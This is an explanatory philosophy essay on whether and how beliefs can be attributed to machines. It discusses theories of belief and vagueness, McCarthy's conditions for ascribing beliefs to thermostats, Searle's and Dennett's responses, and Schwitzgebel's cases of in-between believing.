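# Vague criteria for attributing beliefs to machines

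## What belief is taken to be, and three ways it can come in degrees

Belief is the attitude people have towards whatever they take to be true (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, *Belief*, 2025). This includes creeds and opinions, but also much that people believe mostly without thinking about it, such as that they have heads or that the coffee mug is on the desk. People also talk about machines this way, saying that a thermostat thinks it is cold or that a chess program thinks it is winning. Nobody has a sharp test for when such talk is correct, and in 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed that the criteria should stay rather vague. Whether that is good advice depends on what belief is and what it means for a word to be vague.

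An office program turns off the lights when the motion sensor has registered nothing for ten minutes. Someone sits still with a book, the lights go out, and a colleague says, "It believes the room is empty." Philosophers call this an ascription, meaning a statement that a system believes something, whether or not the system contains a sentence to that effect. The colleague might mean that the program's memory holds a record amounting to "nobody is here", that the program does what would make sense if nobody were there, or just that talking about belief is a handy way to predict what the lights will do. An engineer who takes the remark in the first sense will look for a variable with the wrong value, and may find only a timer and a switch. The remark could still be true in the other two senses.

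### Three accounts of belief

Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept some version of the record-keeping idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). These representationalists hold that a believer has something in the mind or head that represents the world as being a certain way. In Jerry Fodor's version, the representation is a sentence in an inner "language of thought", which the mind manipulates roughly as a computer manipulates machine code. To count as a belief, the sentence must come up in inferences where it is relevant and be available when the believer works out how to get what they want. So a variable called "room empty" would not qualify if no other part of the program ever read it. Fodor also argued that the representations must have parts, which a single on-off variable lacks. Anyone who can think that dogs are insipid and cats resplendent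 can normally think the reverse, and recombining parts would explain why. This account has trouble with patterns of behaviour that have no matching record. For example, a chess program may nearly always bring its queen out early because of how its many strategies interact, although no line of its code has the content "get the queen out early". If representationalists count that pattern as a belief, they have begun to judge by behaviour.

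Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to have the right dispositions, which are tendencies to act, speak, infer or feel in certain ways under certain conditions. Ruth Barcan Marcus held that a person believes something when, given their desires, needs and circumstances, they are disposed to act as if it were so. Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire together, so that to believe the room is empty is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if the room were empty and one's other beliefs were true. An old objection is that no particular behaviour goes with a given belief. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry, and a Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges wrong had good reason to behave as if he thought them right. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, answers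 by including experiences as well as behaviour. He describes believing as "being disposed to do and experience certain kinds of things", so the Muscovite's private disapproval counts as well as what he says aloud. The relevant dispositions form a stereotype, a cluster that people associate with the belief, and a believer can match it well or badly. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that these repairs fail.

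Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson explained belief in terms of how an interpreter could make sense of something. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do: applying the laws of physics to it, assuming that it will work as designed, or treating it as a rational agent and asking what it would do given its beliefs and desires. In his view, a system has beliefs when its behaviour falls into patterns that the rational-agent method captures simply and fairly accurately and that the other methods miss. Davidson imagined meeting a stranger who speaks an unknown language and trying to work out what the stranger means and believes at the same time. A believer is something that could in principle be interpreted in this way. One worry is that the test is too easy to pass, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, note that some unqualified versions might count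 thermometers as believers. Dennett's answer is that attributing beliefs to a system has to explain it better than physics or design does. The lighting program does poorly by that standard, because anyone who knows about the ten-minute timer can predict everything it will do.

The accounts disagree about which things have beliefs. In *Superficialism About Belief*, Schwitzgebel says that on an interpretive account, a being made of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if its outward behavior were always that of a believer, though he doubts this is physically possible. A representationalist would want to know what was inside. Schwitzgebel himself favors a dispositional account, and in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* he objects that representationalists commit themselves to too much about how the mind is built. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss simulated characters that keep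 a log of their observations in English and use a language model to consult it when they plan the day. One of them planned a Valentine's Day party and invited everyone in its village. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such characters have beliefs on every viable interpretive account, and on every viable dispositional account that leaves out conscious experience. On Schwitzgebel's account, which includes experience, a character with no experiences could be at most a borderline believer.

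So someone who has settled on an account of belief must still decide how widely a record must be used, how many of the dispositions must be present, or how much attributing beliefs must improve our predictions. Fred Dretske, a representationalist, thought that how rich a creature's representations must be for it to count as a believer was largely a question of where to draw the boundary of a word.

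### Words without sharp boundaries

A vague predicate is a word with clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases that no further fact seems to decide. "Tall" is the usual example. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, considers only male undergraduates at one university, so that the problem can't be blamed on comparing people from different groups. A student of 200 cm is tall. It also seems that if a student of a given height is tall, so is one 0.1 cm shorter. A student of 199.9 cm is therefore tall, and after a thousand such steps, each of them plausible, we reach the absurd conclusion that a student of 100 cm is tall. This is a sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap because the original version removed grains from a heap one by one.

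Supervaluationists observe that there are many acceptable ways to make "tall" precise. They call a sentence true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and neither otherwise. Degree theorists give each sentence a number from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). Suppose the only acceptable cutoffs for "tall" are 175, 178 and 181 cm.

| Student | Tall if the line is at 175 cm? | At 178 cm? | At 181 cm? | "He is tall", for a supervaluationist | "He is tall", as a degree of truth |
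|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali, 183 cm | yes | yes | yes | true | 1 |
| Ben, 179 cm | yes | yes | no | neither | 2/3 |
| Carl, 176 cm | yes | no | no | neither | 1/3 |
| Dev, 170 cm | no | no | no | false | 0 |

Each number in the last column is the share of acceptable lines that put the student among the tall, though the numbers could be chosen in other ways. The two treatments can give different results when sentences are combined. "Carl is tall or Carl is not tall" is true wherever the line goes, so supervaluationists call it true. Many degree theorists give an "or" sentence the value of its truer half and an "and" sentence the value of its less true half, and work out "not" by subtracting from 1. By those rules, the sentence about Carl gets only 2/3. "Carl is tall and Ben is not" gets 1/3, but it should get 0, because Ben is the taller man and no acceptable line could make it true. Other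 degree theorists can give it 0 because they borrow their rules from probability theory, where the values of the parts do not determine the value of the whole.

Supervaluationists answer the paradox by rejecting the claim that 0.1 cm never makes a difference. Wherever the line goes, some height is the last that counts as tall, so the claim is false on every acceptable line. Oddly, they must then say that some height is the last tall one while declining to say which. Degree theorists can say instead that each step is very nearly true and that the tiny errors add up. Neither group fully gets rid of sharp lines. The table now has an exact boundary between the students who are tall on every line and those who are tall on only some, and ordinary usage doesn't supply that boundary either.

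Timothy Williamson and other defenders of the epistemic view hold that "tall" has an exact boundary and that nobody knows where it is. This keeps classical logic intact, since Carl is either tall or not tall, and one of the two is true. Most people find an exact boundary hard to believe. Speakers made the word up and never chose a cut-off, so it is unclear what could have put the boundary at 177.2 cm and not at 177.3. Williamson replies that the boundary depends on how a great many speakers use the word, in a way about as hard to forecast as the weather months ahead. He adds that knowledge needs a margin for error, so someone who judged correctly right at the boundary would be right by luck and would not know.

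The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes relative from absolute borderline cases, which may be more useful for thinking about machines than choosing between these theories. A relative borderline case is unclear only by a particular method. A mother cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese, but she can calculate his body mass index. An absolute borderline case is one that no method of inquiry could settle. Someone who has only watched the lights go on and off may be unsure whether the program believes the room is empty, and reading the code might settle it. If they have read all the code, run every test and still cannot say, the word "believes" is probably the source of the uncertainty. It is easy to give up too early, though, because some questions that sound unanswerable do have answers. For example, a snake's tail begins where its ribcage ends.

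### Confidence, clear cases and numbers of beliefs

"Believe" is itself a vague predicate, as Schwitzgebel argues in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. But people who say that belief comes in degrees often mean degrees of confidence instead. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The standard way to measure it is with bets. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay at most $0.75 for a ticket that pays $1 if it is open, and their credence is 0.75. Categorical belief, by contrast, is yes-or-no, so one either believes that the restaurant is open or does not. A natural thought is that categorical belief is just a high enough credence, but this leaves open how high the credence must be.

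Some philosophers hold that believing something requires credence 1, or complete certainty. Any lower threshold looks arbitrary (why 0.75 and not 0.749?), whereas there is a real difference between having some doubt and having none. Keefe (2024), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, argues that this precision isn't worth having, because people are almost never completely certain and so would have almost no beliefs. She also rejects the arguments for the view, including Dylan Dodd's. Dodd argued that to believe something is to represent it as being so, and that such a representation leaves no room for the opposite, just as a map with Amsterdam east of Paris leaves no room for its being west. Keefe replies that the map's content rules out Amsterdam being west of Paris but doesn't determine how much anyone trusts the map, since someone could draw the same map to try out a guess.

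Roger Clarke has a subtler defence of certainty. He holds that a person's credence depends on which possibilities they take seriously at the time, so in ordinary life they can have credence 1 that Strasbourg is in France. Keefe objects that nobody, even in a relaxed mood, would think it fair to stake everything they own on this to win £1. Clarke can reply that the offer of the bet makes the person take new possibilities seriously. But there is no sharp line between the possibilities a person takes seriously and those they ignore, so the vagueness that credence 1 was supposed to remove returns there. This seems to be the strongest part of Keefe's case, because removing that vagueness was the main attraction of the certainty view.

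Keefe concludes that the threshold for belief is lower than 1 and vague. Some states are clearly beliefs, some clearly are not, and some are borderline, which she calls vague beliefs. An author might have credence 0.99 in each of the 300 claims in her book. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 5 per cent, so she may reasonably believe each claim and also believe that the book contains a mistake. Keefe accepts this, and gives up the principle that it is always rational to believe whatever follows from one's beliefs. Lotteries are a harder problem for any threshold view. Many people would say that they believe their son is at school but only think it very likely that their lottery ticket will lose, even though they are more confident about the ticket. No threshold, sharp or vague, can count the less probable claim as a belief while excluding the more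 probable one.

That is a reason to take seriously Keefe's further point that confidence is probably not the only thing that decides whether a state is a belief. She compares this with whether grains make a heap, which depends on how they are arranged as well as how many there are. Someone who is slowly forgetting an old neighbour's name may be a borderline case of believing that the neighbour had that name, without their confidence having gradually declined. In Stalnaker's example, a child learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before understanding what a doctor is. The child may say it without any doubt, but it still seems best to say that the child only half believes it.

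How confident a program is doesn't settle how clearly it has a belief. Suppose a better lighting program calculates a probability of 0.55 that the room is empty and dims the lights accordingly. If programs can have credences at all, this one clearly has a weak credence. Now suppose another program records "room empty" as simply true, but the record only appears on a display in the lobby and has no effect on the lights. That program registers no doubt, yet it is much less clear whether it believes the room is empty. An observer's uncertainty about whether a program has a belief is a separate matter. Stephen Schiffer argues that uncertainty due to vagueness follows different rules from uncertainty due to ignorance. Someone unsure about two coin tosses should be less confident that both came up heads than that the first did. But if Donald is borderline old and borderline bald, Schiffer thinks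 one should be just as confident that he is old and bald as that he is old.

The number of beliefs a system has is a separate matter. A program that tracks 4,000 rooms has 4,000 records where the original had one, but if the original record was a doubtful case of belief, so is each of these. Even a person's beliefs are hard to count. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, but is unlikely to have stored each of these beliefs separately. Representationalists usually call such beliefs implicit, meaning that a person has them because they could quickly derive them from something they have stored. How quickly is a matter of degree, so a person may have no exact number of beliefs, even when they clearly believe that there are eight planets.

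## A thermostat and McCarthy's criteria for a good ascription

A thermostat is even simpler than the office lighting program. It became the standard example in this debate because McCarthy wrote in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that we can ascribe beliefs to machines as simple as thermostats. He admitted he said this partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. But the thermostat is also a good test case because everyone knows how it works. If two people who fully understand it still disagree over whether it has beliefs, they must be using different criteria for belief.

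### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

McCarthy calls an ascription legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine that it would express about a person. He calls it useful if it helps us understand the machine's structure, its past or future behaviour, or how to repair or improve it. Ascriptions are most straightforward when we know a machine's structure, but most useful when we hardly know it. The thermostat could therefore be a good case for studying belief, even though nobody needs the concept of belief to understand thermostats.

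Legitimacy is hard to judge. "Maria believes the room is too cold" leads us to expect that she will turn up the heating, say yes if someone asks whether she is cold, and be surprised if a thermometer shows 25 °C. Only the first of these expectations applies to a thermostat. If all of them had to apply, hardly any machine of 1979 would have qualified. McCarthy presumably meant that some core of the information must be the same, such as that cold rooms cause the state and that the state leads to heating, but he did not say how large the core must be.

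McCarthy is more specific about usefulness. He gives six reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when we have its complete listing and could in principle predict its behavior by simulating it and its surroundings. We usually can't tell from the listing what state the program is in, and the facts we can get about that state may be easiest to express as beliefs. A simulation may run a billion times too slowly, or need facts about the surroundings that nobody has. Reasoning from the program's beliefs and goals might establish what it will always do, which no finite number of simulations can. Those beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing. They may also be closer to what the designer had in mind, which helps with debugging. The clearest way to describe how two programs differ may be to say that they believe different things.

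For example, suppose a user complains that a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users, will not run his job. The system may believe that he has just had a turn, or that he has used up his quota. A programmer can often test these guesses while understanding little of how the system works.

McCarthy acknowledges that all six reasons come from limits on what people can find out and calculate. They explain why we would want to ascribe beliefs to a program, but not which ascriptions are correct.

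### Judging a whole set of beliefs

McCarthy writes B(s,p) for a belief predicate, a rule that determines whether a machine in state s believes sentence p. The rule uses internal states because behaviour can mislead, as in his example of someone who thinks you are thick-headed but is too polite to say so. The sentences are in the language of whoever ascribes the belief, so a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold without containing those words or understanding the concept "too cold".

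For a machine with a known structure, we can write such a rule down. A general definition would have to be a rule B(W,M,s,p) that covers any machine M in any world W. McCarthy thought, though he had no proof, that no first-order definition could do this. A first-order definition can generalise about individual things, such as machines, states and sentences, but not about predicates. One reason to expect difficulty is that a state alone doesn't determine what it stands for. A closed switch might represent "The room is too cold" in one machine and "The room is empty" in another, depending on what closes it, what happens next, and which beliefs we assign to the machine's other states.

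McCarthy proposed a second-order definition, β(W,M,B), which determines whether a complete belief predicate B is a good one for machine M in world W. B is good if the beliefs it ascribes match our ideas of what M would believe, even if those beliefs are false. Intuitions about belief are therefore still part of the theory, and the conditions that make up β organise them.

### Seven conditions and a thermostat at 20 °C

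Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 °C. It signals the furnace to turn on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. In between, it sends no signal and the furnace stays as it was. The simplest belief predicate ascribes to the thermostat the belief "The room is too cold" below 19 °C, "The room is too hot" above 21 °C, and "The room is OK" in between. The thermostat also has the goal that the room should be OK. The philosopher John Searle asked McCarthy what McCarthy's own thermostat believed, and McCarthy named the same three beliefs, according to Searle's anecdote in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024).

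The first of McCarthy's seven conditions is that a machine's beliefs should include sufficiently obvious consequences of some of its other beliefs. For example, a building program that believes the whole third floor is empty should also believe that room 304 is empty. Applied strictly, this condition counts against the three-belief predicate, because "The room is not too hot" follows obviously from "The room is too cold" but isn't one of the three beliefs. McCarthy says only that the thermostat does no reasoning.

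Beliefs should also change in a reasonable way. New beliefs should follow from old ones, arrive as messages or come from observation, and the whole set should not change too quickly. The thermostat's beliefs come from observation, so a drop from 20 °C to 18 °C replaces "OK" with "too cold". A predicate that ascribed the belief "too cold" to the thermostat every Tuesday, regardless of the temperature, would fail this criterion.

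A good set of beliefs is also as consistent as possible. Logicians treat consistency as all or nothing, but McCarthy expected that we would sometimes have to ascribe inconsistent beliefs to machines, as we do to people. He calls the thermostat's beliefs consistent because they are independent of one another. But they aren't independent, since a room that is too hot can't also be too cold. They are consistent because the thermostat never has more than one at a time.

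The fourth condition is that the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals, and the more of its behaviour we can explain this way, the better. At 18 °C the thermostat believes the room is too cold, has the goal that the room should be OK, and turns on the heat. If we swapped the labels "too cold" and "too hot", it would be heating a room it believed was too hot.

Two further conditions matter only for some machines. If a machine makes assertions, we should count them among its beliefs unless we also ascribe to it a goal that involves lying. We will also sometimes want to ascribe beliefs about the machine's own mind, such as the belief that it does not know how to fly to Boston. The thermostat sends commands but makes no assertions, and we have no reason to think it has beliefs about its beliefs.

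The last condition is economy. A predicate is better if it involves fewer beliefs, and if they change less, provided that it still accounts for the machine's behaviour and internal changes. McCarthy makes part of this exact. Predicate B1 is better than B2 if B2 includes every belief in B1 and at least one more, and B1 still accounts for all the changes and outputs that B2 does. For example, we should choose the three-belief predicate over one that adds a permanent belief about who won the battle of Waterloo.

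Economy is also a reason not to ascribe beliefs to a stone. If a stone never changes or does anything, there is no behavior to explain, so a predicate that ascribes no beliefs to it is better than one that ascribes some. Real stones warm up in the sun, but the fourth condition doesn't support saying that a warm stone believes the day is hot, because nothing the stone does serves a goal. Complexity doesn't explain the difference between thermostats and stones, since McCarthy found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, which are much more complex than thermostats.

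### A richer predicate and some faults

McCarthy also considers a predicate on which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be.

| Situation | Message to furnace | Belief on the three-belief predicate | Beliefs on the richer predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room at 18 °C, dial at 20 | turn on | too cold | it is 18; it should be 20 |
| Room at 20 °C, dial at 20 | none | OK | it is 20; it should be 20 |
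| Room at 22 °C, dial at 20 | turn off | too hot | it is 22; it should be 20 |
| Room at 17 °C, dial at 20, sensor reads 3 degrees too high | none | OK | it is 20; it should be 20 |
| Room at 17 °C, dial has slipped from 20 to 17 | none | OK | it is 17; it should be 17 |

The three-belief predicate looks more economical. As a room warms from 15 to 25 °C in one-degree steps, the thermostat changes its belief twice under this predicate and ten times under the richer one, and both explain the same messages. But the richer predicate makes it easier to tell faults apart. In each of the last two rows, the owner is sitting in a room at 17 °C and the thermostat sends the furnace no message. The thermostat is wrong about the temperature in the first case and about what the temperature should be in the second. These faults need different repairs, but the three-belief predicate doesn't distinguish them.

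McCarthy was not sure which predicate was better, though he would use beliefs about the temperature when considering errors in the thermometer. The exact part of his economy condition doesn't settle the choice, because neither set of beliefs contains the other. The choice seems to depend on what someone wants to explain. Both predicates have the advantage of fitting a whole class of thermostats. The same beliefs can be ascribed to a model that measures temperature with a metal strip and to one that uses an electronic sensor.

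Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is probably most useful when something has gone wrong. When it was too hot upstairs in McCarthy's house, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. The system could not turn off the hot water because a valve had stuck.

Suppose somebody cuts the wires between the thermostat and the furnace. At 18 °C the thermostat enters the same state as before, but the heat stays off. McCarthy still wanted to say that it knows the room is too cold, because saying so might help someone fix it. If the thermostat has registered the cold, the fault must lie somewhere between it and the furnace. He thought we were entitled to describe the device as a broken temperature control system, which is a different concept from a certain collection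 of parts.

That seems fair if someone is coming to repair it on Monday. It is less convincing if the thermostat has been in a drawer for ten years, even though it might enter the same state whenever the drawer is at 18 °C. There is no obvious moment at which a broken control system becomes a collection of parts. The thermostat with cut wires also resembles the lighting program whose "room empty" record only appears on a display in the lobby. But reconnecting the wires would restore the effects of the thermostat's state, whereas the lobby record never had any effect on the lights.

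### What the good predicates agree on

If several predicates are reasonably good, we need some way to get from them to individual beliefs. McCarthy's rule is that a system believes p in state s if it does so on all the reasonably good predicates. With β read as "reasonably good", the condition is:

for every B, if β(W,M,B), then B(s,p).

This does define belief for any machine in any world. It is second-order, though, because it generalises over predicates.

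The rule works much like supervaluationism about "tall", with belief predicates in place of cutoffs. Ali is tall because he is tall wherever we draw the line, and a machine believes p because it does so on every reasonably good predicate. When the predicates disagree, a supervaluationist would call "It believes p" neither true nor false. McCarthy does not discuss such cases separately, so under his rule the machine does not count as believing p. "Reasonably good" is itself vague, so the rule shares supervaluationism's problem of finding the boundary between clear cases and borderline ones.

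The rule could leave the thermostat with no beliefs. At 18 °C, it believes under one predicate that the room is too cold, and under the other that the temperature is 18 °C and should be 20 °C. No sentence counts as a belief under both predicates. McCarthy's first condition can fix this, because "The room is too cold" is a fairly obvious consequence of the two temperature beliefs, so we could add it to the beliefs under the second predicate.

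A third predicate is harder to deal with. It ascribes to the thermostat beliefs about the air at its sensor, such as that this air is too cold, and the goal that this air should be OK. The thermostat has just as many beliefs as on the original predicate, they change at the same moments, and they explain the same messages. But if someone holds a candle under the thermostat in a cold room, the original predicate gives it the false belief that the room is too hot, while the sensor predicate gives it the true belief that the air at the sensor is too hot. If both predicates are reasonably good, the rule gives the thermostat neither belief.

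A supervaluationist could still say that the thermostat believes something, since this is true on every predicate, even if it believes no one thing on all of them. McCarthy might prefer to rule out the sensor predicate, since people install thermostats to control rooms and β takes account of the world the machine is in. But then the purposes of the people who install the thermostat help determine what it believes.

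### Vagueness, cryptograms and Quine

McCarthy admits that his conditions are somewhat vague. He expected more thought to make them a little more precise, but held that they should "still remain rather vague" because we will want to ascribe belief "in a family of cases". Vagueness and variety are different, though. "Weighs more than a kilogram" is fairly precise and covers bicycles, cats and planets, while "heap" is vague although heaps are much alike. The two are probably connected here because the same conditions have to cover everything from thermostats to people. Conditions strict enough to describe how people reason and talk would exclude the thermostat, and conditions that the thermostat fully meets would be too lax for people.

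The criteria are vague partly because they use words such as "sufficiently" and "reasonable", and partly because McCarthy does not weight the conditions against each other. For example, the first condition favours adding "The room is not too hot" to the thermostat's beliefs and the seventh favours leaving it out, but he does not say which should take priority. He did want exact axioms of belief inside particular programs, where a programmer has to settle such questions.

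He also thought vagueness would be bad if, for example, widely different ascriptions to the same machine all met the criteria. He considered this unlikely for "systems of practical interest", and compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram. A codebreaker guesses at the cipher and at parts of the message until the whole message reads as plausible text. Nobody proves that the solution is the only one, but people almost never find two unless the cryptogram is very short. The letters QXZ could stand for "dog", "cat" or hundreds of other words. A thermostat with three relevant states is like a very short cryptogram, so its rival predicates do not refute McCarthy. A machine with thousands of interacting states should be much harder to interpret in two ways.

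The philosopher W. V. Quine had argued that even unlimited evidence would not settle how to translate a foreign language. Two translation manuals could both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still conflict. One might translate a word as "rabbit" and the other as "undetached rabbit part", with adjustments elsewhere to make up for the difference. In Quine's view, no further fact makes one manual the correct one. The same problem arises for beliefs, since we find out what people believe largely by interpreting what they say. The cryptogram analogy does not help here, because somebody wrote the message behind a cryptogram, so if two solutions conflict, at least one is wrong. People disagree about whether there is anything like an original message behind a machine's states.

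McCarthy argues that if radically different ascriptions were equally good, we would notice unresolvable ambiguities in what we say about our acquaintances. This is weak evidence against Quine. His rival translation manuals fit the same behaviour, so we would not notice the ambiguity in everyday life. People who all learned to interpret one another in the same way would agree about each other's beliefs, even if a different way would have worked equally well.

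The claim is more plausible as a practical one. Talk of rabbit parts is clumsier than talk of rabbits, and economy is one of McCarthy's conditions. Someone who wants to repair a machine can use the simplest predicate that works. McCarthy also describes a test case for his criteria, in which programmers design a program to store its information as sentences and act on what it infers from them. A good second-order definition should admit the predicate that attributes those sentences to the program as beliefs. He says he would be somewhat embarrassed if it equally admitted a predicate that attributed an entirely different set.

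### Searle's objection

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, denied that thermostats have beliefs. The paper is best known for the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who understands no Chinese gives perfect answers in it by following rules for manipulating symbols. Searle says that he is asserting his view of thermostats without arguing for it. He holds that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs, while thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't, and he counts any theory that denies this as false. He says that people are using a metaphor when they say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, and that the metaphor comes naturally because our tools are extensions of our purposes.

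Searle says a real belief must have content that the world can match or fail to match, and must be the kind of thing that could be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious. He also warns that if McCarthy were right, "the mind is everywhere", and strong AI could not explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers.

Part of this list is less of a problem for McCarthy than it seems. On his account the thermostat's belief can fail to match the world, as when someone holds a candle underneath. The thermostat can't be nervous or superstitious, but McCarthy had already said that he would not try to answer objections of the form "Unless it also does X", because he wanted to ascribe mental qualities separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a similar separation. People who reject Searle's link between understanding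 and consciousness might hold that a fancy robot could have beliefs and desires without understanding natural language.

McCarthy answered the charge that minds would be everywhere in an April 1980 draft, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*. He denied that all machinery has beliefs. He wrote that ascribing them is useful only when it is the best way to express what someone knows about a system and the beliefs satisfy axioms like those of 1979. Thermostats sometimes meet these criteria. For example, an adult might tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot.

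The seven conditions don't clearly exclude a light switch. Suppose we say that when the switch is up, it believes somebody wants the light on, and that its goal is to give people the light they want. Its beliefs come from what people do to it, never conflict, and explain everything it does. The economy condition doesn't rule the switch out, because it compares belief predicates with each other and not with a physical explanation. We can still exclude the switch because nobody needs the belief to understand it.

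A heating engineer does not need to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, even if a child finds it helpful. If usefulness is the test, the difference between the mental and the nonmental is partly "just in the eye of the beholder", which Searle insisted it cannot be. McCarthy could say that usefulness only settles whether an ascription is worth making. In that case a light switch's beliefs might be legitimate but pointless, which is close to what Searle was complaining about.

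In 1979, McCarthy called the intellectual benefit of ascribing beliefs to a thermostat modest. In the 1980 draft, he compared the thermostat with 0 and 1, which belong in the number system although nobody needs a number system to deal with an empty set or a set with one member. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), he likened the thermostat to one and a stone to zero. The comparison shows that including trivial cases can improve a theory, but not that the thermostat is a trivial case of belief, because Searle can say that it has no beliefs at all.

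McCarthy's later notes, *Themes from John Searle* (1987), come closer to an argument. They describe a system that heats each room to suit whoever is in it. Somebody might tell a child that if she carries her grandfather's pipe into her room, the system will think he is there and heat the room to his liking. McCarthy argues that the simple thermostat is continuous with systems like this one. Perhaps it is, but that doesn't show that the thermostat has beliefs, just as a series of small steps from a student of 100 cm to one of 200 cm doesn't show that the shorter student is tall. In the same notes he retreats to "weak" mental qualities, which correlate with behaviour in only some of the ways that a person's do. He adds that the difference between weak and genuine mental qualities is not clear to him.

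### Dennett's enriched thermostat

In *True Believers*, Dennett starts with a thermostat that has about half a dozen beliefs and desires. They have little to do with heating, since someone could move the thermostat from the boiler to a refrigerator and it would work without any internal change. He then gives it several ways of finding out about the temperature, such as a camera that can recognise shivering people, and several ways of doing something about it, such as buying fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the thermostat could do unchanged and fewer equally good ways to interpret its internal states, until in practice, though never in principle, only one interpretation remains.

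We would expect this from the cryptogram analogy, since the additions make the cryptogram longer. The sensor predicate, for example, would no longer work, because a device that detects shivering people responds to more than the air beside it. Dennett sees no particular point at which the thermostat starts to represent the world. He accepts that rival interpretations are always possible and that this matters in theory, but thinks it makes almost no practical difference with people.

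In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett suggests a test for when to attribute beliefs. Saying that an animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide food groups together many kinds of behaviour, triggered by different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, so describing the animal in terms of wanting and thinking gives us something that chemistry does not. The thermostat on the wall seems to fail this test, because one simple mechanism explains every time it turns on the heat. Dennett's enriched thermostat would pass. McCarthy could reply that thermostats in general share no single mechanism, so the three beliefs better describe what they have in common. If that is right, Bennett's test may rule out beliefs when we explain one thermostat but allow them when we explain thermostats as a class.

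## People and dogs on the border of believing

"Believes" has borderline cases among people as well as among machines like thermostats. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel imagines Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent. She has studied the research more than most people, finds the case for equality compelling, and has often argued for it. Yet in much of her daily life she reacts as if black people were less intelligent. She may know this about herself and wish it were otherwise. It is unclear whether she believes that all races are equally intelligent.

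### What Juliet says, does and feels

Juliet has only some of the dispositions that go with believing in equality.

| Situation | Juliet's reaction | Does it fit the belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone disputes racial equality in a debate | She defends it sincerely and forcefully | yes |
| She thinks the question over alone | She reaches the same judgement | yes |
| Someone makes an openly racist remark | She is shocked and condemns it | yes |
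| She looks around a new class on the first day | Some students look bright to her, but never the black ones | no |
| A black student makes an insightful comment | She is more surprised than if a white or Asian student had made it | no |
| She grades essays and guides discussion | Her bias affects both | no |
| She helps to choose an office manager | She needs more evidence to think a black applicant intelligent | no |
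| She chats with a black cashier | She expects less wit | no |
| She notices her bias and tries to correct it | She reads black students' comments generously, and sometimes ends up patronising them | partly |

The case is complicated because her words and gut reactions don't fall neatly on opposite sides. Her shock at a racist remark is as spontaneous as her surprise at a good comment, and her low opinion of an applicant is a judgement about the applicant's intelligence, not just a gut reaction.

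Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that Juliet has the belief or that she lacks it. He calls such cases in-between believing. He compares her to his computer, which is almost always stable but tends to crash after a print job. It is fair to call the computer stable if his son wants to play games on a plane, but not if a friend wants to print her dissertation. Similarly, "yes, she believes it" is a good answer for someone who wants to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, and "no" is a good one for a black student deciding whether to take her class. Someone with no particular purpose in mind does best to describe what Juliet does and when.

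Someone can clearly hold a belief despite some mismatch with the usual pattern. A skater who believes the ice is thin may fail to warn others because he would enjoy watching them fall in. A man who trembles on a glass floor high above the ground still believes that it will hold him, because little else about him suggests otherwise. Juliet departs from the pattern much more broadly, including in her inferences about who is clever. Schwitzgebel has no exact rule for when to excuse a mismatch. He suggests, roughly, that we should reject an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation useless. He also expects some cases to fall between believing and in-between believing, so the boundary of the middle category is vague too.

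Juliet argues for racial equality without hesitation in the debate, but on the hiring committee she leans the other way. Being only half confident wouldn't explain this, because someone with a credence of 0.5 would hesitate in both settings.

Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler give a simpler answer about people like Juliet. They would say that she believes in equality, because they think belief is the part of the mind that responds to evidence and argument. Gendler calls the source of our automatic reactions "alief" instead. Schwitzgebel replies that habits respond to evidence too. When he starts parking in a new lot, he soon heads toward it automatically as he leaves his office. And Juliet's considered judgement may respond to evidence less than it seems to, because it is tied to her politics.

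David Hunter's view implies that Juliet has the racist belief, although she judges it to be false. Schwitzgebel would choose this answer if forced to, since it better captures how she treats the people around her, but it leaves out how she reasons when she stops to think. Darrell Rowbottom suggests that in such cases a person's degree of belief shifts with the setting. If so, it is hard to say what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. She can also react in racist and egalitarian ways at once, as when she undervalues a black student's essay on racial equality while agreeing with its conclusion.

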